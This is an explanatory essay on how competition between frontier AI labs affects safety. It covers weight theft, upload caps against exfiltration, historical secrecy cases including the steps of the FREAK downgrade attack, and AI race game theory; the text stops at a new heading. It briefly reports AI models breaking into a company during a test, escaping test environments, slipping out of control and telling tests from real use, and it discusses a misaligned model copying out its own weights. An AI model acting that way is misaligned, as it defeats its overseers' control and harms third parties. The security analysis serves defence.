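# The race to secure frontier AI: does security competition speed up or slow down safety work?

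## What securing frontier AI means, and how rivalry could help or hurt safety

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A few companies build these models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the United States. Securing a frontier model means keeping outsiders and disloyal insiders from stealing it or tampering with it. Companies and governments increasingly approach this task as part of a security competition, in which each tries to gain or keep a lead in AI because it fears what a rival would do with the same technology.

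Security practice (locks, guards, network controls) differs from safety practice, which is what a developer does to keep its own model from causing harm. Safety practice includes testing, safeguards, monitoring and alignment research (work on getting models to pursue the goals their developers intend). A company could protect a dangerous model well from theft, or test a model carefully but leave it easy to copy. Researchers disagree about whether security competition helps or hurts safety practice, and there are plausible mechanisms for both effects.

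### How developers make a model, and what a thief could take

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer runs huge quantities of text and other data through a network and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until the network predicts the data well. Post-training then makes the raw model useful. In one well-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, and further training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. *AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), heise online's summary of an international scientific review, reports that capability gains increasingly come from post-training.

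Before release the developer tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and compares the results with thresholds in its safety framework, a published policy that ties safeguards to capabilities. Release usually means that customers send requests to the developer's computers and get answers back, while the weights stay where they are. (Some developers publish the weights instead, and then there is nothing left to steal but the methods.)

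Anthropic combined protections against misuse and theft when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The company had not determined whether the model crossed its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but it applied the stricter protections anyway. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections*, the measures against misuse included safeguard classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests and answers, and a programme to find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past the safeguards. More than 100 other controls protected the model's weights from theft.

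RAND, an American research organisation, describes the weights as a developer's "crown jewels". Anyone who copies them can run the model immediately. Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads an industry group on AI security, pointed out in a talk that anyone with a copy can also remove the model's safety training (Thiergart (2025), in *Security*).

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), covers research secrets, the techniques and know-how that make models better or cheaper. Between 2012 and 2023, such advances halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. A thief who had taken the method of training models with human feedback before its publication would have had no model to run, but could have used it to improve every later model of their own, given the chips, data and engineers.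 Secrets are also much harder to guard than weights, because they sit in code, documents and people's heads, and a valuable one may be short enough to reveal in conversation at a party.

### Theft, misuse and misalignment

Theft is the most familiar danger. Thiergart's example is a Google engineer who walked out with more than 500 documents about chip design.

A permitted user can misuse an AI model without breaking into it, even when the model is working as its developer designed it. Criminals already use general-purpose AI in cyberattacks, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

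*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) defines misalignment, by contrast, as harmful behaviour that comes from the model itself despite good human intentions. During a safety test in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

One of these dangers can lead to another. Stolen weights make misuse easier because the thief can remove the safeguards, and a misaligned model might try to steal its own weights by copying them outside the developer's systems.

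### Controls that serve several purposes, and controls that collide

Limits on outbound network traffic are the clearest example of a control that works against more than one danger. Model weights are very large files. If the cable leaving a data centre can carry only so much data per day, even an intruder who controls every computer inside cannot copy the weights out faster than that. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* made the early detailed case for such limits.

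The cap has to be high enough to let through all the text the model produces for customers. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, a post about a paper by Roy Rinberg and colleagues, gives rough figures of about 1 terabyte for the text OpenAI produces each day and about 1 terabyte for a frontier model. With a cap alone, stealing the model would therefore take about a day. In practice it would probably take longer, because a thief using all the capacity would cut off every customer, and someone would notice.

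Redwood proposes compressing the strong model's answers. The developer keeps a weaker model, whose theft it could tolerate, both inside and outside the protected area. It then sends the strong model's answers as corrections to the weaker model's predictions, so predictable words take almost no data to send. Redwood thought a hundredfold saving plausible, which on the figures above would stretch one day to about a hundred. It gave a 25% chance that the scheme would cheaply force thieves to enter the building in person, and a 60% chance that it would at least be a useful line of defence.

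A cap on how fast data can leave a developer's systems works the same way whether a foreign spy or the model itself is trying to move the weights. Anthropic installed a preliminary version in May 2025. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protection against the most capable states, proposes a physical cap. It says that defences against misaligned models "substantially overlap" with defences against states, but it contains nothing specific to misaligned models yet.

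I would not lean too hard on that overlap.

A cap on outbound data protects model weights because they are large. It would not stop the theft of a research secret a few lines long, or the traffic an AI agent needs to break into somebody else's server. An intruder might also leave the weights in place and run the model there, unmonitored.

Secrecy brings security into conflict with safety. For Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the central principle for protecting research secrets is compartmentalisation, which means splitting up knowledge so that few people hold all of it. At the highest security levels, this involves isolated facilities and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. These measures also exclude people who might have spotted a flaw.

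In November 2026, for example, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave METR access to internal information for the assessment, then redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose how much they relied on redacted material, but readers could not check the reasoning themselves.

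Anthropic has responded to this problem by letting a few trusted outsiders see what the public cannot. The company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. This creates a security risk, because the evaluator becomes another target. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen a key for accessing public models in March and probed its systems in May. It believes they reached nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security.

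How much security hinders outside researchers depends a good deal on which asset a lab is guarding. Outsiders can test a model over a network connection without holding its weights, so locking up the weights hinders them fairly little. They lose much more when a lab locks up its research methods and internal results.

### How rivalry could slow safety work

Rivalry could hurt safety most simply by shortening testing. A developer that expects a rival to release next week has a reason to stop testing this week. *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, 2026) reports that some outside testers now get days instead of weeks, and that several testers often share one connection with a usage cap. Rivalry is probably part of the explanation, but Axios also found that tests have become very expensive to run, and that companies grant access voluntarily, so testers have to stay on good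 terms with them.

Rivalry may also divert people and chips from safety work. The same engineers can often work on capability or on safety, and a chip running a safety test can't be used to train the next model at the same time. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) makes this argument for a race in which every party places enormous value on arriving first, and adds that such a race would make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some experimental support for the general idea, since players who lagged leaned more towards the unsafe option.

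Competition may also close the work to outside review. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster and former OpenAI researcher, raised this concern in April 2025 in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. AGI here means a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. If a company built one in secret, Kokotajlo argued, a few dozen people would have to judge whether it was trustworthy, and a similarly small group would decide which of their concerns to act on. Opening the safety case and the models to outside scientists could bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the problem. Those multiples are a guess, but it seems right that outside access would add brainpower.

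### How rivalry could speed it up

Rival labs face many of the same thieves, which gives them a reason to share security controls. The security chief of OpenAI and a deputy security chief of Anthropic contributed to the SL5 draft. The labs also have a standing body for such work, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported nonprofit that published *The AI Security Landscape*. But Felstead (2025) warns in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust action could deter labs even from cooperation that plainly benefits the public.

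Customers and governments can also push developers toward safety. A bank choosing between two models of similar ability has reason to prefer the one less likely to embarrass it. One commenter in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, argued that developers will want to avoid an AI version of the Three Mile Island reactor accident because of the backlash. The commenter suggested that developers form a jointly owned insurer and police each other through it. According to another comment, the pressure to cut corners can be expected to be stronger in AI than in the car and chemical industries, because in AI the winner may take everything.

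Rivalry can also lead companies to copy each other's safety practices. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve companies and finds recurring components, including capability thresholds and security for model weights. However, a copy can be weaker than the original. After Anthropic promised evaluators employee-level access, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the step but judged that it fell short of Altman's pledge.

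The most ambitious argument is that good security protects a developer's lead and so gives it time to be cautious. A developer six months ahead could spend three of those months on testing and still finish first, provided nobody steals its work in the meantime. Kokotajlo used to hold a similar view, believing that openness would feed a race that somebody would win by cutting corners. He gave it up when he came to think that rivals will race about as hard as they can whatever the leader announces, and that foreign spies will learn what is happening even if the public does not. He noted that Stalin knew more about the American atomic bomb project than Congress did. His preferred compromise is to keep the weights away from terrorists while telling the public what the newest systems can do.

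Kokotajlo objects to secrecy, and his objection leaves the case for guarding weights mostly intact. The weaker part of the argument is the assumption that a developer will use its lead to slow down. A lead allows this but doesn't require it, and a company that is six months ahead may prefer to extend its lead to nine months.

### Rivalry in capability and rivalry in security

Labs compete on capability by trying to build the strongest model first, and on security by trying to keep their models and methods from each other or to show customers and governments that their protection is better. These two kinds of competition can conflict. *Closing the AI Security Gap* warns of a race to the bottom on security standards, in which firms skimp on protection as they might on testing. Thiergart said in 2025 that the strict compartmentalisation typical of secret government programmes would reduce AI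 companies' productivity too much. The SL5 group therefore aims to give labs the option of switching on its highest protections within six months.

The distinction affects how to interpret a lab's actions. If a lab cuts a test short to release sooner, the cause is probably rivalry in capability. But if it withholds the results of a completed test to protect a trade secret, slowing the race would not by itself make it publish them.

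### What would count as evidence

Days of testing before release are the easiest to count, but they measure effort more than quality. A lab with better automated tests may need fewer days. Some models can also tell a test from real use and change their behaviour, so longer testing is not always more informative.

The share of staff and computing power that goes to safety would be a more direct measure of diversion, but outsiders can rarely see it. Anthropic, for example, lists compute among the commercially sensitive information it cannot publish, so competition makes diversion harder to measure.

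Two reports differ sharply in how much evidence was withheld, but they cover different subjects, so they don't show whether AI companies became more secretive. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) dealt with AI agents slipping out of control inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and the evaluators reported almost no redactions that mattered to their conclusions. By November, Anthropic was withholding most of the key evidence for a report on how fast AI was speeding up its research, a subject far more useful to a competitor.

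Incident counts have a similar weakness. Grey and Segerie report that the AI Incident Database, a public register, had documented more than 1,000 cases by 2025, but the total grows with the number of people using AI and with companies' willingness to disclose incidents. A lab that discloses everything will look worse than one that discloses nothing. A rate, such as incidents per million hours of agent work, would be more informative if developers reported on the same terms.

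Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Researchers can therefore observe how much effort goes into safety much better than they can observe how safe the models are.

The hardest part is working out what would have happened with less competition. Cotra notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training in 2026 to improve safety, after a run of misalignment incidents. With less competition, they might have slowed earlier, or they might have had weaker models and no incidents to respond to. Comparing one lab before and after a change in its rivals' position helps a little, but models and testing methods change over the same period. Sudden outside restrictions, such as a ban on chip exports or an order limiting who may use a model, allow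 a better comparison because they affect some developers and not others, on a date none of them chose.

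## Secrecy and safety in nuclear weapons, cryptography and virus research, 1940 to 2015

Predictions about how security competition will affect AI often rest on older cases, chiefly nuclear weapons, encryption and dangerous viruses. In each field, a government or a group of scientists restricted a technology, or the knowledge behind it, because they feared how others would use it. Enough time has passed to see some of the effects of these restrictions on safety.

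### Physicists stop publishing on fission, 1940

In early 1939 physicists learned that a uranium nucleus hit by a neutron splits and releases more neutrons, so a chain reaction might be possible. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, asked colleagues to keep such results from German scientists, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway. Only in 1940 was there an agreement, when the American physicist Gregory Breit persuaded journals to send papers on uranium to a committee before publication. The scheme was voluntary, and authors could still claim priority later. The paper announcing plutonium did not appear until 1946.

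Secrecy had at least one plausible success. American physicists kept quiet about their finding that very pure graphite would work in a reactor. A German team tested graphite and got a discouraging result, and the German project relied on scarce heavy water instead. Historians disagree about how much this mattered, since the project was short of other things too. But the silence also alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov, who noticed in 1942 that American journals had stopped printing work on fission and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project.

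The wartime secrecy that followed nearly caused an accident, which Richard Feynman described in a lecture, *Los Alamos from Below*. The Army had not told staff at Oak Ridge, the Tennessee plant that enriched uranium, how a bomb worked. They knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed, but not that a much smaller amount could start a chain reaction when dissolved in water, because water slows neutrons. A visiting physicist, Emilio Segrè, saw how they were handling the solution and warned them of the danger. Los Alamos then sent Feynman to explain the physics, and the engineers redesigned the plant.

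An AI company that divides knowledge among its teams runs the same risk as Oak Ridge, because the people operating a model may not know what another team has learned about it. The 1940 agreement is a weaker guide to AI. It involved a small group of academics with a common enemy who wanted to publish but agreed not to, whereas AI companies already have commercial reasons to keep their methods secret.

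### Locks on nuclear weapons, and who got help with them

After the war the United States guarded its weapon designs closely, even from allies, but it shared the idea behind one safety device, the permissive action link (PAL). A PAL is a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from detonating until someone enters the right code. President Kennedy ordered PALs for American weapons in Europe in 1962. That December John McNaughton, a Pentagon official, described the idea in a public speech, partly so that the Soviets would hear it. An unauthorised Soviet launch would have killed as many Americans as an authorised one, so the United States stood to gain from better Soviet locks.

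The United States did not help every rival in this way. In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding compares American dealings with the Soviet Union, China, Pakistan and post-Soviet Russia, and argues that the difference depends partly on how complex the safety technology is. Engineers can share a simple safety device by describing it, but a complex one depends on tacit knowledge, which people pick up by working alongside someone who already has it. Passing that on takes long contact between the two sides' weapons scientists, which can expose secret designs, so it tends to happen only where the scientists already trust each other.

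Early permissive action links (PALs), locks that prevent unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon, were simple enough to explain in a speech. Later versions were built deeper into the weapon, so explaining them meant explaining parts of the warhead. American and Russian laboratories did some work of this kind in the 1990s, under a 1994 agreement on warhead safety and security. The Clinton administration declined to share PALs with China because it feared revealing too much about American weapons, and accusations of Chinese espionage ended most contact between the two countries' laboratories in 1999. After 2001 the United States gave Pakistan fences, detectors and training, but not PALs. Pakistani officials also worried that an American PAL might contain a hidden switch for disabling the weapon.

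Technology can't be the whole explanation, though. Sharing ways to guard nuclear material against theft reveals much less about warheads than sharing PALs does, and China and the United States opened a joint centre for this work outside Beijing about ten years ago. According to NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, strategic competition has since "derailed official engagement". Experts from the two countries still met there unofficially in July 2026.

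The shared interest carries over to AI quite well. If a misaligned Chinese model could harm Americans, the United States has a reason to want it safer, and the same holds in the other direction. The PAL, however, has no good counterpart in AI. The lock stays with the warhead, so a thief gets a weapon that is hard to fire. Safety training also stays with a model's weights, but a thief can train it away, as Thiergart pointed out. A thief can also copy weights repeatedly without removing the originals, whereas stealing a warhead yields only one weapon and leaves it missing from storage.

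### Open unless classified: the directive of 1985

In the early 1980s American officials feared that the Soviet Union was collecting research from American universities. A panel of the National Academy of Sciences found in 1982 that universities accounted for very little of the damaging leakage. In September 1985 President Reagan's National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189) made it policy that "to the maximum extent possible, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted". If the government needs to control the results of fundamental research it funds, the directive requires it to classify them.

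The directive was meant to prevent science from being unclassified but still partly secret. Clear rules help safety wherever outsiders find flaws, since researchers who aren't sure what they're allowed to disclose will often say nothing. But the directive exempts controls already written into law, and its definition of fundamental research excludes proprietary research.

The second limit matters more for AI. A university group with federal money can rely on NSDD-189 when it publishes a new jailbreak. But companies build frontier models mostly with private money, and the directive gives nobody a right to see what they have learned. When Anthropic redacted METR's report in November 2026, it was protecting commercial information, which the directive never covered.

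### Weak encryption for foreigners, and the bill in 2015

The exception for existing laws mattered a great deal in cryptography, because the US government had long treated encryption as a munition. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, export law could apply to a researcher who discussed advanced cryptography at a conference in the United States if foreigners were present.

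The State Department generally let companies export commercial encryption only with 40-bit keys. A key is a string of binary digits, and each extra digit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try. Forty bits allow about a trillion keys, and the 56-bit American standard of the time allowed 65,536 times as many. For RSA, a method whose security depends on how hard it is to split a large number into its prime factors, the export limit was 512 bits.

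The US government restricted exports of strong encryption because it wanted to keep reading foreign traffic. Companies replied, with some justification, that foreigners could get strong encryption elsewhere. The cryptographer Matthew Green recalls in *Attack of the week* (2015) that foreign users could easily get past the checks on downloading strong browsers. American firms such as RSA Security hired developers abroad, because importing strong encryption was easier than exporting it. The government relaxed the rules in steps from 1996, and by January 2000 companies could export encryption with keys of any length to most customers.

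By then the weak ciphers were built into the web's software. Netscape had designed SSL, the protocol that protected web connections, while the export limits were in force. American servers had to serve both strong American browsers and weak exported ones, so the browser and server began each connection by agreeing on a cipher. The export ciphers stayed in the software after the rule ended.

In March 2015 researchers announced an attack, FREAK, that brought them back into use. It needs an attacker who can intercept traffic between a browser and a website, and it works like this:

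1. The browser asks the server for ordinary RSA encryption.
2. The attacker changes the request to ask for export RSA.
3. The server replies with a 512-bit key, signed with its genuine long-term key.
4. The browser should reject a weak key that it never asked for, but a bug makes it accept.
5. The attacker factors the 512-bit number and so obtains the matching private key.
6. The browser uses the weak key to encrypt the secret from which both sides derive their session keys. The attacker decrypts it, and can then read and alter everything that follows.

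Factoring one export key took about 7.5 hours and cost $104 in rented computing. A common type of server created one such key at start-up and reused it until the next restart, so an attacker who factored the key could read every connection they intercepted in the meantime. The researchers demonstrated the attack on the website of the National Security Agency (NSA), the intelligence agency that the limits were meant to help.

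Logjam followed a few months later. It attacked Diffie-Hellman key exchange, in which the two sides agree on a prime number *p* and a base *g*. One side picks a secret number *a* and sends the remainder when *g^a* is divided by *p*. The other does the same with a secret *b*. Both can then compute the remainder for *g^(ab)*, which becomes their shared secret. An eavesdropper has to work out *a* or *b* from the transmitted remainders, which is very hard when *p* is large. Export rules had limited *p* to 512 bits.

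Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues explain in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* that most of the work of breaking an exchange depends only on the prime *p*, and 92% of the popular sites that still allowed the export version used one of two primes. After a week of computation on each prime, the team could break individual exchanges in about 70 seconds. The attacker again switches the request from strong to export encryption. This time the attack doesn't need a browser bug, because the server's signature does not cover the choice of cipher and the browser accepts the weak prime as an ordinary one.

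Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) scanned the internet for servers that still accepted export RSA, and the Logjam team ran a similar scan for export Diffie-Hellman.

| | FREAK | Logjam |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Secure sites among the million most popular domains | 9.6% | 8.4% |
| Servers with certificates that browsers trust | 36.7% | 3.4% or 4.9% (the paper gives both) |
| Work for the attacker | 7.5 hours and $104 per key | A week per prime, then about 70 seconds per connection |

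These figures are shares of servers that would accept the weak mode, not counts of actual thefts, and FREAK also required the visitor to have a vulnerable browser. After the problem became public, the 36.7% fell to 6.5% within about a week and to 1.8% a year later, according to Adrian (2016), in *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography*. Programmers who wrote the bugs and operators who never switched off old ciphers share the blame with the government. Still, Adrian seems right that FREAK would not have existed without the regulations, since there would have been no export keys to fall back to.

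How far this applies to AI depends on the kind of restriction. The closest parallel would be a foreign edition of a model with weaker protections, or a built-in route for government access. Such a weakness would be hard to confine to foreigners and might stay in the software long after the policy had changed. A ban on chip exports, or the June 2026 order on two of Anthropic's Claude models, limits who gets the product without requiring anyone to build a weaker one. Encryption is also unusual because the restricted capability was the protection itself. A competent programmer abroad could rewrite a strong cipher from a published description, but building a frontier model takes a great many chips, so AI controls should at least be harder to get around.

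### The bird flu papers, 2011 to 2012

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, found mutations that let H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in flu research. The virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person (Epstein 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). The teams sent their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

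US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which had no legal power over the papers, for advice. In December 2011 the board unanimously recommended that the journals leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments, because it thought the benefits did not justify the risk of misuse (*Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* gives its reasoning). Authorised researchers would still get the full details, according to *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity*. In January 2012 the two lead authors and 37 colleagues agreed to pause such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year.

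The board reversed itself in March 2012, after the authors revised the papers and presented new data. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and a 12-to-6 vote to publish the substance of Fouchier's after corrections. The majority thought the revised papers did not show how to make a virus both highly lethal and airborne. It also thought that knowing the mutations could help health officials watch for them in wild birds, and that redaction could damage the international cooperation that flu surveillance depends on. Kawaoka told Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* that the team could explain how few further mutations viruses already circulating would need.

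The six dissenters concluded that Fouchier's paper did enable near-term misuse. They also doubted that surveillance was fast enough to benefit soon. The 18 expert advisers thus disagreed about the risk of misuse even though they had the same manuscript and a classified briefing. Both papers appeared in 2012, Fouchier's only after the Dutch government had required an export licence for it.

The compromise of December 2011 had depended on a way to give the full details to only some people. In March the board was still calling for one, and noted that many of the obstacles were legal. AI companies can restrict access more easily. They can let a chosen tester use a model over a network, monitor that use and withdraw access later, which isn't possible with a research finding once someone has read it.

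The dispute did more for safety by changing how experiments were reviewed and funded before they began. A US policy of March 2012 required funding agencies to review certain work on 15 pathogens and toxins, and a framework of February 2013 set conditions for funding experiments like Fouchier's. For example, the virus had to be one that could arise naturally, and there had to be no safer way to answer the research question.

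When debating publication, the board worried more about deliberate misuse than about accidents in laboratories that might repeat the experiments. In 2014 leading US government laboratories reported that they had shipped live anthrax by mistake, found forgotten vials of smallpox and contaminated a mild flu strain with H5N1. The government then paused funding for some experiments expected to make the viruses behind flu and two other respiratory diseases, SARS and MERS, more dangerous. Redacting a paper can keep a method from a terrorist but doesn't prevent laboratory accidents, and an AI lab could similarly keep every detail of a model secret and still lose control of it.

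The more useful lesson seems to be to review AI work before training starts, and not only at release. The US government could set conditions on the virus research because it was paying for it, but reviewing AI work would need a different means of enforcement. Even the 2024 US virus policy applies only to government-funded work, and Epstein notes that covering private research would take new regulations or legislation.

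### When safety knowledge can be shared without capability

Health officials could use the mutations listed in Fouchier's paper to watch for dangerous viruses, but an attacker might be able to use the same list to make one. The benefits of strong encryption were just as hard to separate from its risks. The early PAL was much easier to share safely, because a Soviet engineer could use the idea of a coded lock without learning anything about an American warhead.

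AI safety and security methods differ in how much sharing them would help a rival compete. Reinforcement learning from human feedback began partly as safety research, but a laboratory that had shared the method with a rival for safety reasons would also have given away a large commercial advantage. By contrast, a limit on outbound data can protect a rival's model weights without making the model more capable.

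RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) takes the PAL case as a precedent for helping China with AI safety, but warns that the help must not advance China's capabilities. Its "safer bet" is to avoid technical matters and cooperate on risk management procedures and incident reports. That is a sensible start, but it gives up joint technical work, which, if Ding is right, is how scientists build the trust needed for harder exchanges. Governments that only exchange procedures may lack that trust when they need it.

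Even an incident report can reveal a laboratory's capabilities. If a laboratory reports that its model broke out of a test environment, a rival learns that such a model exists and roughly what it can do, much as Flyorov learned something from the missing papers. But the report doesn't explain how to build the model, so reporting seems worthwhile in most cases.

A harder objection is that safety makes a technology more usable. A state that trusts the locks on its nuclear warheads may keep more of them ready to fire. A company that can stop its AI agents from deleting customers' files can sell them to banks. On this view, sharing almost any effective safety method helps a rival compete, even if the method reveals nothing about how to train a stronger model. The objection is strong between companies but weaker between governments that fear an accident, because an American official who worries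 about a Chinese model escaping control should be glad if the method works, even if China then uses the model more.

Safety tests are probably the best candidates for early sharing. Running a test for whether a model tries to copy its own weights would not show a rival how the sender's model works. The rival could also inspect the test's code for anything hidden, which Pakistan could not easily have done with an American lock. But it could train its model to pass that particular test without changing the underlying behaviour, so the sender would be wise to withhold some tests.

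## The first theories of an AI race and the first withheld model, 2016 to 2022

In the 2010s there was no AI race to observe, so researchers who worried about one used game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Much of the later theory builds on one short model from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman), which appeared in 2013 as a technical report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and in 2016 in the journal *AI and Society*.

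### A race in which caution costs speed

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each decides how careful to be. The model has five quantities:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and *µ*.
- *µ* is the highest possible capability. Caution costs a team at most 1 point, so a larger *µ* means that skill matters more and cutting corners matters less.
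- *s* is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e* is enmity, from 0 (a team doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0.

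Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, where no team could do better by changing only its own choice. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know.

If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, every team chooses *s* = *µ*/(*en*), capped at 1. To see why, suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning is worth *se* more than losing to an equally careful rival, so it gains *εse*/*µ*. But it would have won one race in *n* anyway, and those wins are now riskier, so it loses *ε*/*n*. The team stops lowering its safety when the gain equals the loss.

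If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses *s* = *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again capped at 1. Weak teams take more risks because they have little chance of winning otherwise.

If every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the leading team chooses a safety level of *s* = Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its capability lead over the next team and *e* is the level of enmity between teams.

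### Two teams with numbers

In one example, two teams know each other's capability, *µ* is 1 and enmity is 0.5. Team A has a capability of 0.8 and team B has 0.6. With a gap of 0.2, A chooses a safety level of 0.4, so its score (capability minus safety) is 0.4. B could match that score by dropping its safety to 0.2, but its AI would then work only 20% of the time, which is worth 0.2 to B. If B lets A win, A's AI works 40% of the time and B values that success at half, which is also worth 0.2, so B gains nothing by overtaking A.

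If A had chosen 0.5, its score would have fallen to 0.3. B could then have won with a safety level just under 0.3, more than the 0.25 it would get from losing. So 0.4 is the highest safety level A can choose without making it worthwhile for B to overtake it, and the race ends in disaster 60% of the time.

If B steals some of A's work and reaches 0.7, the gap halves, A's safety falls to 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. This is the mathematical form of the argument that good security gives the leader time to be careful. The argument depends on the model's assumption that the first AI decides the outcome, which leaves a team no use for a lead except to improve safety.

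### Enmity, numbers and knowledge of rivals

Averaging over all the capabilities the teams might have gives the overall chance of disaster. For small *µ* it is:

- 1 − *µ*/(*en*) when nobody knows anything;
- 1 − *nµ*/((*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)) when teams know only their own capability;
- 1 − *µ*/(*e*(*n* + 1)) when everyone knows everything. Once *µ* exceeds *e*, this formula gains an extra term, (*µ* − *e*)^(*n* + 1)/(*e*(*n* + 1)*µ*^*n*).

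With *µ* = 1, the formulas give these results:

| What teams know | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0% | 50% | 60% | 80% |
| Own capability only | 56% | 67% | 72% | 83% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 67% | 83% |

Nobody knows the real value of *µ* or *e*, so the percentages are not forecasts, and the model is more useful for showing what raises or lowers the danger. Less enmity reduces the danger whatever the teams know. One proposal for reducing enmity is a windfall clause, in which companies promise in advance to give away part of any enormous profits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on the same model.

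Extra teams usually increase the risk, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. With *µ* = 5 and enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to about 1.3%, because the winner is more likely to be capable enough to be cautious.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that complete ignorance of capabilities is never more dangerous than knowledge of them. Whether teams should know each other's capabilities depends mostly on enmity. At enmity 0.5, making capabilities public lowers the risk for two teams from 56% to 42%, but at enmity 1, with *µ* = 2, it raises the risk from 33% to 42%. When capabilities are private, a reckless team wins only if every team is weak, but when they are public, this can also happen if two strong teams are close in capability.

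On this account, bitter rivals would do better to hide their progress. But Armstrong and colleagues noted that secrecy also makes it harder to build the trust that an agreement to slow down would need.

### When the better team can lose

The result about knowledge turns on an assumption that the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replaced it with a contest in which luck plays a part. If the two sides' scores are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first side wins with probability

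e^(*mk*₁) / (e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂)),

where e is the usual mathematical constant (not enmity) and *m* measures how decisive the race is. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning when *m* is 1, about 65% when *m* is 6, and 99% when *m* is 50.

With high enmity and a very decisive race, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge, as in the earlier model. In less decisive races, private knowledge is more dangerous. The switch comes at *m* = 6 in the main numerical example. This happens because cutting corners helps little when luck matters, so even a leader with a close rival can be more cautious, while two sides that discover they are far apart have less to compete over.

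Their historical example is the "missile gap" of the late 1950s. Soviet leaders boasted about their missiles without showing them, and the US Air Force estimated that they would soon have hundreds. By 1961, when the US government learned the truth, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. The case shows how exaggerated fear of a rival's hidden arsenal can drive a race, but it is less direct evidence about safety, because the race mostly led to more missiles, not carelessly built ones.

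AI development is probably less predictable than in the 2016 model, because a lab with more chips and better researchers doesn't always produce the next advance. If so, letting rivals know roughly how far along the others are may be safer than it is in that model.

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom considered the effects of sharing the technology itself, rather than revealing how good it is. Publishing code and scientific results spreads the benefits of AI in the short run, but it also helps laggards keep up. Near the end of a race, a leader with close rivals might be unable to use any safety method that took time or made its system weaker. Bostrom saw openness about safety techniques and a project's goals as more clearly beneficial. The worry about sharing code and results assumes that a lab can still get ahead. If every lab published everything at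 once, none could, and Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds that labs would then slow down.

### Why a company might want rules for everyone

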